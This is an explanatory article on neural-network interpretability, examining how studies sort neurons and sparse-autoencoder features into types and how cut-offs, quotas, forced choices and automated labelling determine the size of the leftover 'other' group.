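# Leftover categories in classifications of neurons and features: how they form and what they show

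## How units are sorted into types, and what can be left over

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts, instead of from rules that a programmer writes down. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Much of the work is classification: researchers go through the parts and sort them into types, for instance parts that respond to edges in a picture or parts that respond to one particular word. Usually some parts fit none of the types. Studies file them under "other", "unclassified", "general" or "shared", and "leftover group" is a neutral name for all of these. ("Residual group" would be the natural phrase, but the word is taken. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from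 and adds to.)

The label "other" gives very little information about the neurons it covers. Four hundred neurons with that label might share a function that nobody has recognised, or nobody might have had time to look at them. Judging how much of a network researchers understand requires knowing which is true.

### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

A neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation, and a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is well above zero. In many image networks, the same neuron runs at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations. Researchers still count it as one neuron, and also call it a channel or a filter.

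Transformers contain attention heads as well as neurons. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes which other tokens are relevant and brings information over from them. In BERT base, an early transformer language model, each head outputs 64 numbers per token and a whole layer outputs 768. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), counts every one of these numbers as a "neuron", whichever component produces it. So a study of "the units of BERT" might sort heads or the 64 numbers inside each head, and the totals will differ depending on which it sorts.

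Sometimes a single neuron represents a concept, and sometimes several neurons represent it jointly. Sajjad and colleagues call these "focused" and "group" neurons. To recover concepts that neurons represent jointly, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few features from a long list. Each feature, or latent, corresponds to a fixed pattern across many neurons, and researchers can sort latents into types as they do neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 latents from all the layers of transformers that process images.

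"Unit" covers anything that a study sorts, whether it is a neuron, a head or a latent.

### The sorting procedure

Researchers who classify units first choose which ones to look at, then measure some property of each, such as how strongly it activates on numerals. They set a cut-off, name each group of units that passes (a named type), and put the rest aside. The measurement and the cut-off together make up the sorting rule.

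The search for types can start from the units or from the concepts. Kádár and colleagues, in work that the survey describes, started from the units. They read the 20 five-word stretches of text that activated each neuron most and decided what those stretches had in common. Mu and Andreas started from concepts. They marked every sentence in which a neuron's activation exceeded a threshold, marked every sentence that contained a given concept, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. When researchers start by reading examples, the leftover group consists of units in whose examples they saw no pattern. When they start from a list of concepts, it consists of units that matched none of them, which can be most of the units. In a listing from MIT CSAIL, only 13 of 96 first-layer units in an image network pass the cut-off for overlap with a labelled concept.

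Suppose a layer of a language model has 1,000 neurons, and researchers are looking for three types: neurons for numerals, for French text and for closing punctuation. For each neuron and each property, they divide the neuron's average activation on tokens that have the property by its average activation on all other tokens. A neuron passes for a property if this ratio is 5 or more. If 300 neurons pass for exactly one property (120 for numerals, 100 for French, 80 for punctuation), these make up the named types, and the remaining 700 go under "other".

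Those 700 got there in four ways.

- **Never examined (100 neurons).** The computing budget ran out after 900. Nothing at all follows about what these neurons do.
- **Inactive (50).** They never activated on the text that the researchers used, so the ratio has no value. The usual term is dead units, though the term is relative to the data: a neuron for Korean looks dead on text that contains no Korean.
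- **Matched to several types (70).** They passed for two or three properties, and the scheme allows one type per neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, such as numerals and French, is polysemantic. It lands under "other" because it matches too much.
- **Examined without a match (480).** They activate, and they pass for nothing. A neuron for German would be here, because German is not on the list. So would a neuron with a ratio of 4.8 for numerals.

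The correct figure for the unclassified share of this layer depends on how researchers count. It is 70% for the whole layer, 65% if they count only the 850 neurons that they examined and that activated, and 56% if they also treat a neuron with several matches as classified. Researchers can even leave no unit unclassified, either by assigning every unit to its best-scoring type however low the score (a forced choice), or by defining one class as everything that the others exclude (an exhaustive scheme). An exhaustive scheme still has a leftover group, but counts it as a class.

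### The InceptionV1 classification of 2020

In 2020, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI made an early and unusually thorough sorting of this kind. It covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sorting grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time on every neuron in the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had already argued in *Zoom In* that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights.

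The team sorted the neurons using their own judgement. For each neuron, they could look at a synthetic image optimised to activate it (a feature visualisation), photographs that activated it strongly, and its connections to the layers before and after. They then grouped neurons that seemed similar into families. (Automatic matching against a fixed list of concepts had produced some odd labels, including "cat" for a neuron that seemed to detect left-pointing whiskers.) Some neurons had whole articles devoted to them, while many others got a few minutes of attention.

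| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (28), colour contrast, uncategorised |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Gabor, complex Gabor, low frequency, colour contrast, multicolour, colour, hatch, uncategorised |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | high-low frequency (15), black-and-white versus colour (9), curves, small circles, triangles |
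| mixed3b | 480 | curve-related shapes (30), object boundaries, fur, early head detectors |

A Gabor filter responds to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. A complex Gabor does too, but its response depends little on the edge's exact position or on which side is dark. Colour-contrast neurons respond where one colour meets a nearly opposite one.

The leftover group in the first layer is small. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the work, 85% of that layer's filters belong to the two main families, which leaves about 15%, or nine or ten neurons. The team called even the features that fit a family "messy" and suspected that training was the cause, because InceptionV1 predates several techniques that help the training signal reach a deep network's early layers. If so, some of the leftovers may be detectors that didn't fully form.

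The difficulty is different by the fifth layer, mixed3b. By the newsletter's count, that layer has over a dozen complex families, but the team still reported many neurons that fit no neat category. These neurons can't be described simply in terms of edges and colours, and they aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be a step towards detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. Like the 480 in the invented layer, these neurons were examined and fitted no type.

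The team described the families as ad hoc collections that people had defined. It suspected that some were "real", but called many of the others categories of convenience or categories in which it had low confidence. It left open whether the whole taxonomy reflects true clusters or is, in words quoted in the newsletter, "ultimately somewhat arbitrary". That uncertainty also applies to the leftover group, which contains whatever the named families exclude.

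Some of the families have support from outside the sorting. In InceptionV1, many layers consist of parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until they rejoin. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) checked which branches contain the members of certain families. All 9 of the black-and-white versus colour detectors in mixed3a are in one branch that holds 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, and random placement would produce this less than once in a hundred million times. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch of 96 out of 480, which is even less likely by chance. These branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, so, as Voss and colleagues acknowledge, the branching may not be the whole cause. Even so, it is hard to see how a purely arbitrary family would line up with the network's wiring like this. The neurons in mixed4a, the layer after the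 five, are an example of the unexamined kind of leftover. Voss and colleagues had no full taxonomy for that layer and could say only that its small branch appears to specialise in complex shapes and 3D geometry.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) made a second check in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. A tuning dimension is an attribute of the input, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activations. Dey and colleagues collected activations from a million ImageNet images and used independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce each of the first two layers to 16 dimensions. In both layers, they found all seven attributes that the Gabor and colour-contrast families had led them to expect: the frequency, angle and phase of edges, and four pairs of contrasting colours.

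This is decent evidence that those families capture something in the network, although, as the paper notes, people reading visualisations tend to notice what they expect. It is not evidence about the leftovers, because Dey and colleagues formed no hypothesis about the uncategorised neurons and so had nothing to look for. Unlike a named type, the label "uncategorised" gives the next researcher nothing specific to test.

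### Five readings of a leftover group

Several explanations could account for a group like the one in mixed3b, and each could be true of a different part of the group. They make different predictions, many of them about ablation, in which researchers set a unit's output to zero or some other fixed value and see how the model's behaviour changes.

The most ambitious interpretation is that the leftover units share one real function missing from the list of types. If so, ablating the whole group should damage some recognisable ability, and damage it more than ablating an equal number of units picked at random from the same layers. The units should resemble one another more than they resemble units of the named types, either in what activates them or in what they connect to. They might also be located together, as the black-and-white detectors are. A different but reasonable sorting rule should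 group roughly the same units together.

Alternatively, the group may hold many small types that nobody has found yet. One type that could easily have stayed in such a group comes from *Zoom In*'s programme. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other, as where a sharply focused object meets a blurred background. Nobody had expected these neurons, which make up only 6% of mixed3a. Researchers found them because they were going through the early layers systematically. They confirmed the type using feature visualisations, real photographs, artificial test patterns at many orientations and an analysis of the incoming weights. They then found similar neurons in three other networks, each about 30% of the way through the layers. If a leftover group consists mostly of undiscovered types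 like this, it should shrink as people study it more, and it should split into clusters that pass the same tests as the older types. Ablating the whole group would cause various faults with no common theme.

A third possibility is that the leftover units combine types already on the list. Dey and colleagues note that some neurons respond strongly to a diverse range of stimuli. The top examples for such a unit should fall into separate, familiar groups, such as numerals and French. Two or three known types together should then predict the unit's activations well, while any one of them predicts poorly. A method that separates mixtures, as a sparse autoencoder is meant to, should turn much of the leftover group into features that researchers have already named. The half-formed animal detectors of mixed3b could be mixtures of this kind, but they could equally belong to small types for which it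 is hard to describe what the members share. The top examples alone may not settle which explanation is right.

Some units may do nothing. Training rewards a network for correct answers, and *Curve Detectors* points out that InceptionV1's training contains no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons. A unit may be dead, or it may activate regularly but have no effect because later layers give its output almost no weight. If the leftover units do nothing, ablating them should leave the model's performance unchanged on a wide range of inputs, not only on the text or images used in the study. The units have to be ablated together as well as singly, because two units that can substitute for each other will both look idle when removed one at a time. Sajjad and colleagues point out that trying every combination is computationally intractable, so all practical methods are approximations.

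Finally, the leftover group may be an artefact of the sorting rule. In the invented layer, a neuron with a ratio of 4.8 for numerals is "other" and one with 5.1 is a numeral neuron, though the two may behave almost identically. If most of the group consists of such artefacts, a plot of the scores should show no gap at the cut-off, and the units just below it should look and act like those just above. Lowering the cut-off to 3, or replacing the ratio with another sensible measure, should move a large share of the group into the named types. Two research teams with equally defensible rules would then report leftover groups of quite different sizes, with few members in common.

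## How cut-offs and quotas set the size of the group

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted all 352,256 neurons of the language model OLMo-7B-0424 in two ways. A scheme based on what each neuron does to the model's output left 99.2% of them as "other". A scheme based on the angles between each neuron's weights left none as "other", although it put 54.6% in a class defined by what its members do not do. The neurons were the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the sorting rules.

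### Roles based on the output

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, devised the output-based roles for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In OLMo-7B the list has 4,096 numbers. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token likelier to come next. By comparing a neuron's output vector with the matrix's entry for each token, researchers can estimate which tokens the neuron promotes and which it holds back. There are five roles:

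- **Prediction** neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and leave the rest roughly alone. One in GPT-2 raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression** neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition** neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.
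- **Entropy** neurons make the whole prediction more or less confident while hardly changing the order of the tokens.
- **Attention deactivation** neurons make an attention head put its attention on the start of the text. There is almost nothing there to bring over, so the head has little effect.

These are all matters of degree, so Gerstner and Schütze had to choose a cut-off for each. Partition neurons have a high variance across the vocabulary. They chose to have 1,000 of them, which put the variance cut-off at 0.0007. Prediction and suppression neurons have a high kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's extremes stick out from the rest. To keep these neurons from overlapping with the partition neurons, they set the cut-off at an excess kurtosis of about 231 (a bell curve has 0). Two neurons in the last layer stood out as entropy neurons. Four neurons that did not already have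 another role passed a cosine cut-off of about 0.71 for attention deactivation.

That makes 2,735 neurons with a role and 349,521 without. All but six of the 2,735 depend on the decision to have 1,000 partition neurons. The partition neurons depend on it directly, and the 1,729 prediction and suppression neurons depend on it indirectly, because their cut-off had to prevent overlap with the partition class. If Gerstner and Schütze had chosen to have 10,000 partition neurons, "other" would have contained about 97% of all neurons.

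A round-number cut-off is a sensible way to get a manageable set of clear cases, and Gerstner and Schütze did use the roles to find neurons for close study. But the cut-off doesn't measure how many neurons in OLMo lack a role. Gurnee and colleagues included every neuron with a kurtosis above 10 when they compared prediction with suppression in the last layers of a GPT-2 model. The models differ, so the two cut-offs are not strictly comparable, but one near 10 would presumably move many OLMo neurons out of "other".

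### Classes based on weight angles

The second scheme uses a feature of newer models that GPT-2 lacks. OLMo's neurons are gated, which means that each one compares the residual stream with two vectors instead of one. If *x* is the residual stream (after a rescaling step), *g* the neuron's gate vector and *i* its input vector, then

activation = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*i* · *x*)

where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^−*z*), a smooth function that is close to *z* for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. The neuron then adds this activation times its output vector *o* to the stream.

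Because *i* · *x* can be negative, a gated neuron's activation can be too, so the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. This complicates the output-based roles, because a neuron whose output vector points towards "again" predicts that word when its activation is positive and suppresses it when its activation is negative. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its weights, a method they describe as not very trustworthy. In *GLUScope* (2026), they later counted the signs for one "again" neuron whose activations should be mostly positive, judging by its weights. In 67.7% of cases the gate term was positive and the input term negative, so the activation was negative. Some of OLMo's prediction neurons may therefore be suppression neurons, though this would not change the number under "other".

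The weight-based scheme avoids the problem because it needs no activations. It uses the cosine between pairs of vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For cosines with the gate vector, only the size matters, because flipping the signs of *i* and *o* together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Two cosines then give six classes.

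| Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine beyond ±0.5 | Gate–output cosine within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| In between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Suppose the residual stream contains a direction that represents "the next word is *review*". Enrichment and depletion neurons both respond to that direction, but the first adds more of it and the second removes some. The conditional versions do this only when the gate vector detects something else, such as that the next word should be a verb. A proportional change neuron responds to *review* through its gate and adds or subtracts *review* in proportion to something else. An orthogonal output neuron adds a direction that it doesn't respond to.

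Gerstner and Schütze call the other five classes "input manipulators" and define orthogonal output as their negation, so every neuron gets a class. They present this as an advantage over roles that cover a small fraction of neurons. The same definitions would also classify every neuron in a network of random numbers, with practically all of them in orthogonal output, so the full coverage is not a finding about OLMo. The 45.4% of OLMo's neurons that are input manipulators is a finding, because a random network would have essentially none.

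The two schemes together give the following table. (Gerstner and Schütze also mark some neurons as "atypical" because the angle between the gate and input vectors is not the expected one. Here they are counted with the rest of their class.)

| Input-output class | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Entropy or attention | "Other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 238 | 260 |
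| Conditional enrichment | 62 | 0 | 179 | 0 | 122,106 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | 187 | 0 | 112 | 2 | 546 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | 87 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 12,356 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | 136 | 206 | 155 | 2 | 23,443 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0 | 190,832 | 192,377 |
| Total | 1,319 | 410 | 1,000 | 6 | 349,521 | 352,256 |

Orthogonal output makes up 54.6% of all the neurons and also 54.6% of the "other" group, so the label "other" gives almost no information about a neuron's input-output class. The two shares had to be close because the "other" group contains nearly all the neurons. Whichever 2,735 neurons had received a role, orthogonal output would have made up between 54.3% and 55.0% of the remainder.

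The neurons with a role differ from the rest. Depletion neurons make up 11% of the neurons with a role but only 0.2% of all neurons in the model, while conditional enrichment neurons make up 9% of those with a role but 35% of the model. Location may partly explain this, since depletion neurons and neurons with prediction or suppression roles both occur mostly in the last layers.

### How far from zero is "orthogonal"?

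"Orthogonal" means at right angles, with a cosine of zero. The class in the table includes cosines up to 0.5, which is very far from zero in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

If the space is rotated so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other direction, scaled to length 1. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. If OLMo's weights were random, probably none of its 352,256 neurons would have either cosine beyond 0.08. The scheme counts a cosine of 0.4 as orthogonal, although it is more than 25 standard deviations from zero.

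Neuron 29.4180 (number 4,180 in layer 29, counting from zero), which Gerstner and Schütze use to illustrate orthogonal output, is an example of this. Its input–output cosine is 0.07, but its gate–output cosine is −0.41, about 26 standard deviations from chance. The overlap also makes sense in terms of words, because the output vector points towards "there", which is among the words the gate vector points away from. The neuron activated most strongly after "here or", where the next word was "there".

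Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, because training could push many vectors in a layer towards a few common directions, and then even unrelated neurons would have cosines well above 0.016. Pairing each neuron's gate vector with the output vectors of its neighbours would show how much of the 0.41 is due to this. A high cut-off can also be defended, because with a cosine of 0.41, only about 16% of the output vector's squared length lies along the gate direction, so most of what the neuron adds is new. Gerstner and Schütze describe 0.5 as "relatively permissive", which is true compared with the ideal cases, where the cosines are close to 1, but it is strict compared with chance. They chose it because they thought it gave a more informative classification.

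The choice of cut-off seems to matter, because most of the six worked examples, one per class, are close to it. It would matter little if most neurons were far from it.

| Neuron | Word it affects | Gate–output cosine | Input–output cosine | Class with a cut-off of 0.5 | Class with a cut-off of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 0.505 | 0.706 | enrichment | enrichment |
| 28.9766 | well | 0.412 | 0.598 | conditional enrichment | enrichment |
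| 31.9634 | again | 0.722 | −0.854 | depletion | depletion |
| 29.10900 | these | −0.499 | −0.578 | conditional depletion | depletion |
| 30.10972 | when | 0.581 | −0.418 | proportional change | depletion |
| 29.4180 | there | −0.406 | 0.067 | orthogonal output | proportional change |

Four of the six neurons change class when the cut-off drops to 0.4, leaving no example of orthogonal output. Neuron 29.10900 misses plain depletion by less than 0.001. Gerstner and Schütze picked these neurons for having a clear effect on particular words, so the proportion that would change class across the whole model could be quite different. They acknowledge that the line between the conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary.

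The same problem appears when Gerstner and Schütze plot every neuron in a layer by its two cosines. They found no cluster around the origin, where both cosines are near zero, though one should appear there if orthogonal output were a natural class. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model they focus on and consider representative of the 12 they examined, many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below zero on the input–output axis. They concluded that even these neurons manipulate their input to some extent. This fits the last of the five readings of a leftover group, in which there is no gap at the cut-off and neurons on both sides of it belong to the same clusters. Much of the 54.6% is therefore probably weak enrichment and weak depletion.

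### Quotas

Researchers using a cut-off decide how strong a property must be and then count the neurons that qualify. If they use a quota instead, they take a fixed number of neurons in which the property is strongest, so they choose the sizes of both the named type and the leftover group in advance.

The 1,000 partition neurons are a quota. A more influential one is in a method for finding neurons that respond to particular human languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it as language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses the measure. For each neuron, the calculation has three steps:

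1. For each language *k*, find *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
2. Divide each *p*ₖ by the sum of all of them, so that the results, *p*′ₖ, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, LAPE = −Σₖ *p*′ₖ log *p*′ₖ.

Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity, and high when the activity is spread evenly. With seven languages and natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0 (active in only one language) to 1.95 (equally active in all seven). A neuron that activates on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 0.75. If it activated on 30% of tokens in each of the other languages instead, its entropy would be 1.91, close to the maximum, although it would still be twice as active on French as on any other language.

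No particular entropy marks the point where a neuron becomes language-specific, so Tang and colleagues take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require a neuron to activate often enough in at least one language, because step 2 hides the difference between a neuron that activates on 60% of French tokens and one that activates on 0.6%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, which has 2.29 million neurons, they identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons, which is 1% of the total. The number would have been the same if a tenth of the network had a strong preference for one language, or if preferences were weak throughout, as long as enough neurons met the activity requirement.

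The neurons that LAPE selects affect how well the model answers in their languages. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Setting the Chinese-specific neurons to zero lowered the average rating of the Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The average rating of the French answers fell much less, from 4.19 to 3.56. This is good evidence that the top 1% contains neurons that specialise in a language, but it does not show whether there are also specialised neurons outside the top 1%.

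*Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries quotas from 1% to 5%, which alone sets the leftover group at 95% to 99% of the neurons considered. Tang and colleagues went up to 10% in one experiment on French. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the 1% rule to languages and again, with different texts, to cultures. They report 3,523 selected neurons in Llama-2-7b and 4,588 in Llama-3.1-8b. These are 1% of the models' 352,256 and 458,752 neurons, so the newer model's count is higher only because it has more neurons.

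A quota also guarantees that a type will have members. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English, and warned that it depends heavily on its thresholds. The usual 1% cut-off selected very different numbers of neurons for different languages, which made comparison hard, so they took about 400 for each. C# closely resembles several other programming languages, and they found it hard to identify neurons whose removal would harm performance on C# alone. The quota still gave C# about 400 neurons, so the count does not reflect this difficulty.

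Fixed conditions can produce a much smaller group than a quota. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to about two million sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. They kept a feature only if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples for some language. Its activation probability in every other language also had to be less than half of its highest. Only 540 features, or 0.03%, passed, while a 1% quota would have kept about 20,000. The conditions are still a choice, and looser ones would have let more features through, but unlike the size of a quota, the number that passed depends on what the features do.

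### Confidence cut-offs and forced choice

Researchers can also measure how well each neuron fits every type and then set a minimum fit. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* for LLaVA 1.5 (7B), a model that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. It has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total, the same number as OLMo-7B.

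Xu and colleagues ran 23,000 pairs of images and descriptions through the model. For each neuron, they kept the 50 pairs that activated it most and scaled its activations to a maximum of 10. A pair counts as visual-activated if more than four image tokens (small patches of the picture) score above 2, and as text-activated if more than two text tokens score above 3. They then labelled each pair visual, text, multimodal (both) or unknown (neither), and calculated the proportion of the neuron's 50 pairs in each category.

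When Xu and colleagues counted only neurons with more than 80% of their pairs in one category, they found that 5.4% of all neurons were visual, 14.2% text, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% unknown. The remaining neurons, about 69%, had no confident type.

Xu and colleagues also assigned each neuron to the type with its highest proportion, a forced choice that reduced the 69% to zero. A neuron with 40% visual pairs, 30% multimodal, 20% unknown and 10% text becomes "visual-prone". In principle, 14 pairs out of 50 are enough to decide the type, if each of the other three categories has 12. They acknowledge that many of the assignments are uncertain, and chose the suffix "-prone" for that reason. But a chart of the four resulting types doesn't show which neurons had 49 pairs of their assigned type and which had 15.

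The forced choice also obscures that the 69% were examined and produced a result. A neuron with a 40–30–20–10 split is better understood than one with no recognisable pattern. It responds to images in some contexts and to text in others, which none of the four types covers. InternVL 2.5 (8B), a second model that Xu and colleagues tested, has a quite different mix of confident types (8.6% visual, 5.6% text, 3.5% multimodal and 12.8% unknown), but the share without a confident type is again about 69%. With only two models, the match may be a coincidence.

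The number of "unknown" neurons, a separate leftover group inside the scheme, also depends on the cut-off. In LLaVA, 3.2% of neurons have at least 90% unknown pairs, and 14.6% have at least 60%. Even the choice between "more than 80%" and "at least 80%" seems to matter. Xu and colleagues give 5.7% in one place and 6.4% in another, presumably because some neurons have exactly 40 unknown pairs out of 50.

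Xu and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be redundant and poorly optimised. To test the neurons' importance, they removed them and used GPT-4 to grade the model's answers to questions about 1,000 images. The full model got 65.6% right. It got 58.9% right without the 14.6% of neurons that were at least 60% unknown, and 54.3% right without the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but they do contribute to the model's answers, since removing them lowered its score by nearly seven percentage points.

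The definition of a text-activated pair may explain part of that loss. A pair qualifies only if at least three text tokens score above 3, and a particular word often appears only once or twice in a description. If a neuron responds to a single word that doesn't split into several tokens, most of its pairs count as neither visual nor text, however strongly it activates. The neuron would then be classed as "unknown", even though its function is very simple.

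## Concept lists and test inputs that miss what a unit does

A unit with a clear function can be left over even when the cut-off is reasonable. Researchers may have no name for what it responds to, as with the German neuron in the invented layer, or they may never run the input that activates it, as when they test a Korean neuron on text without Korean. Network Dissection, a method that compares units in image networks with a fixed list of labelled concepts, cannot identify a concept outside that list. If a language model describes each unit in its own words, no list is needed, but some units with clear functions still go unrecognised.

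### Automated labelling

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* set out a labelling procedure in 2023, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, later refined. In the refined version, it has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show some of these excerpts to a second language model, the explainer, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
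3. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, along with excerpts that the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the neuron's actual activations.

Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The random ones penalise descriptions so broad that they fit almost any text. If *a* is the actual activation on a token and *p* the predicted one, the score is the correlation between them:

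*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The bars stand for averages. A perfect match scores 1, and a description that has nothing to do with the neuron scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "due" in "Forms are due on Friday" and 0 on the other four words. The description "the word *due*" leads to exactly those predictions and scores 1. "Text about deadlines" also fits the sentence, but a simulator given that description might reasonably predict 5 for "Forms" and 10 for both "due" and "Friday", which would score only 0.56. With the second description, the neuron would fail a cut-off of 0.8 even though its behavior is very simple.

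OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI said that some neurons may represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. But the labelling was clearly part of the problem, because scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after thinking of counterexamples, and when more capable models wrote the descriptions. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. A better explainer shouldn't help much if a neuron has no describable function, so the other 99.7% must have included many neurons with a describable function that GPT-4 missed.

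By October 2024, Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, had labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 in total. On neurons that they also labelled by hand, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. The comparison may favour the automatic descriptions a little, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator used for scoring on machine-written text. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

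Their most effective improvement was to have the explainer try many times and keep the best description. For one neuron in the last layer, the top excerpts include a legal notice in capitals, a Russian answer about data sets and an Italian sentence about black holes. In one attempt, the explainer described them as terms related to technical information or official documentation, which scored 0.01. Three other descriptions scored 0.04, 0.08 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and their Cyrillic equivalent, scored 0.86. With only one attempt, this neuron would probably have ended up in the leftover group. The average score rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the size of the group depends partly on how much computing is used.

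The excerpts also limit what an explainer can find. Choi and colleagues combined web pages with a million chatbot conversations to bring out a wide range of behaviour, but each excerpt had at most 95 tokens, including a fixed opening of 30. If a neuron tracked something over several pages, that would have been hard to detect. They kept only the strongest activations, so their descriptions can also miss what a neuron does at weaker ones, and they found cases where the model's behaviour depended on those weaker activations. They labelled the most positive and the most negative activations separately. One neuron is strongly positive on text about the East Coast of the United States and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest, and a study of positive activations alone would have missed the response to the Pacific Northwest.

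Even a correct description can fail at the scoring step. Some Llama neurons respond to special markers, such as the one that opens a text. The simulator shared Llama's vocabulary and at first couldn't score descriptions that contained these markers, so Choi and colleagues added four tokens to its vocabulary to stand for them. Otherwise, a neuron with one of the simplest functions in the network would have looked unexplained.

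Explainer models are much more capable now than in 2024, so the same procedure would presumably leave fewer neurons in the leftover category. It would still describe only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops and could be either preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences.

### A classifier with no "none" option

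An explainer produces a description for every neuron, even when there is no good one. Similarly, a forced choice among types gives every unit a type, even when none fits. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) show what is lost when a choice is forced. They sorted questions about animals instead of units, so the experiment is only an analogy, but they knew the right answer in every case.

They taught GPT-2 small a set of facts about animals, then trained a stack of three sparse autoencoders on its activations. The first had a dedicated feature for each of 18 animals. The second had one for each of six classes (mammals, birds, amphibians, fish, insects and molluscs), and the third had one for vertebrates and one for invertebrates. When the model processes a question about a cow's lifespan, the features for cow, mammal and vertebrate should each have the highest score at their level.

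Guo and colleagues then asked about 24 animals outside the original 18, four from each class, with 100 questions per animal. The highest score at the animal level was typically half what it had been for the trained animals. But training had given this level only 18 animals to choose from and no option for "none of these", so the test usually assigned one of the 18 anyway. It tended to label pigs as cows, newts as salamanders and tuna as salmon. The test could abstain when no feature had a clear lead, but it did so on only 12.9% of the questions.

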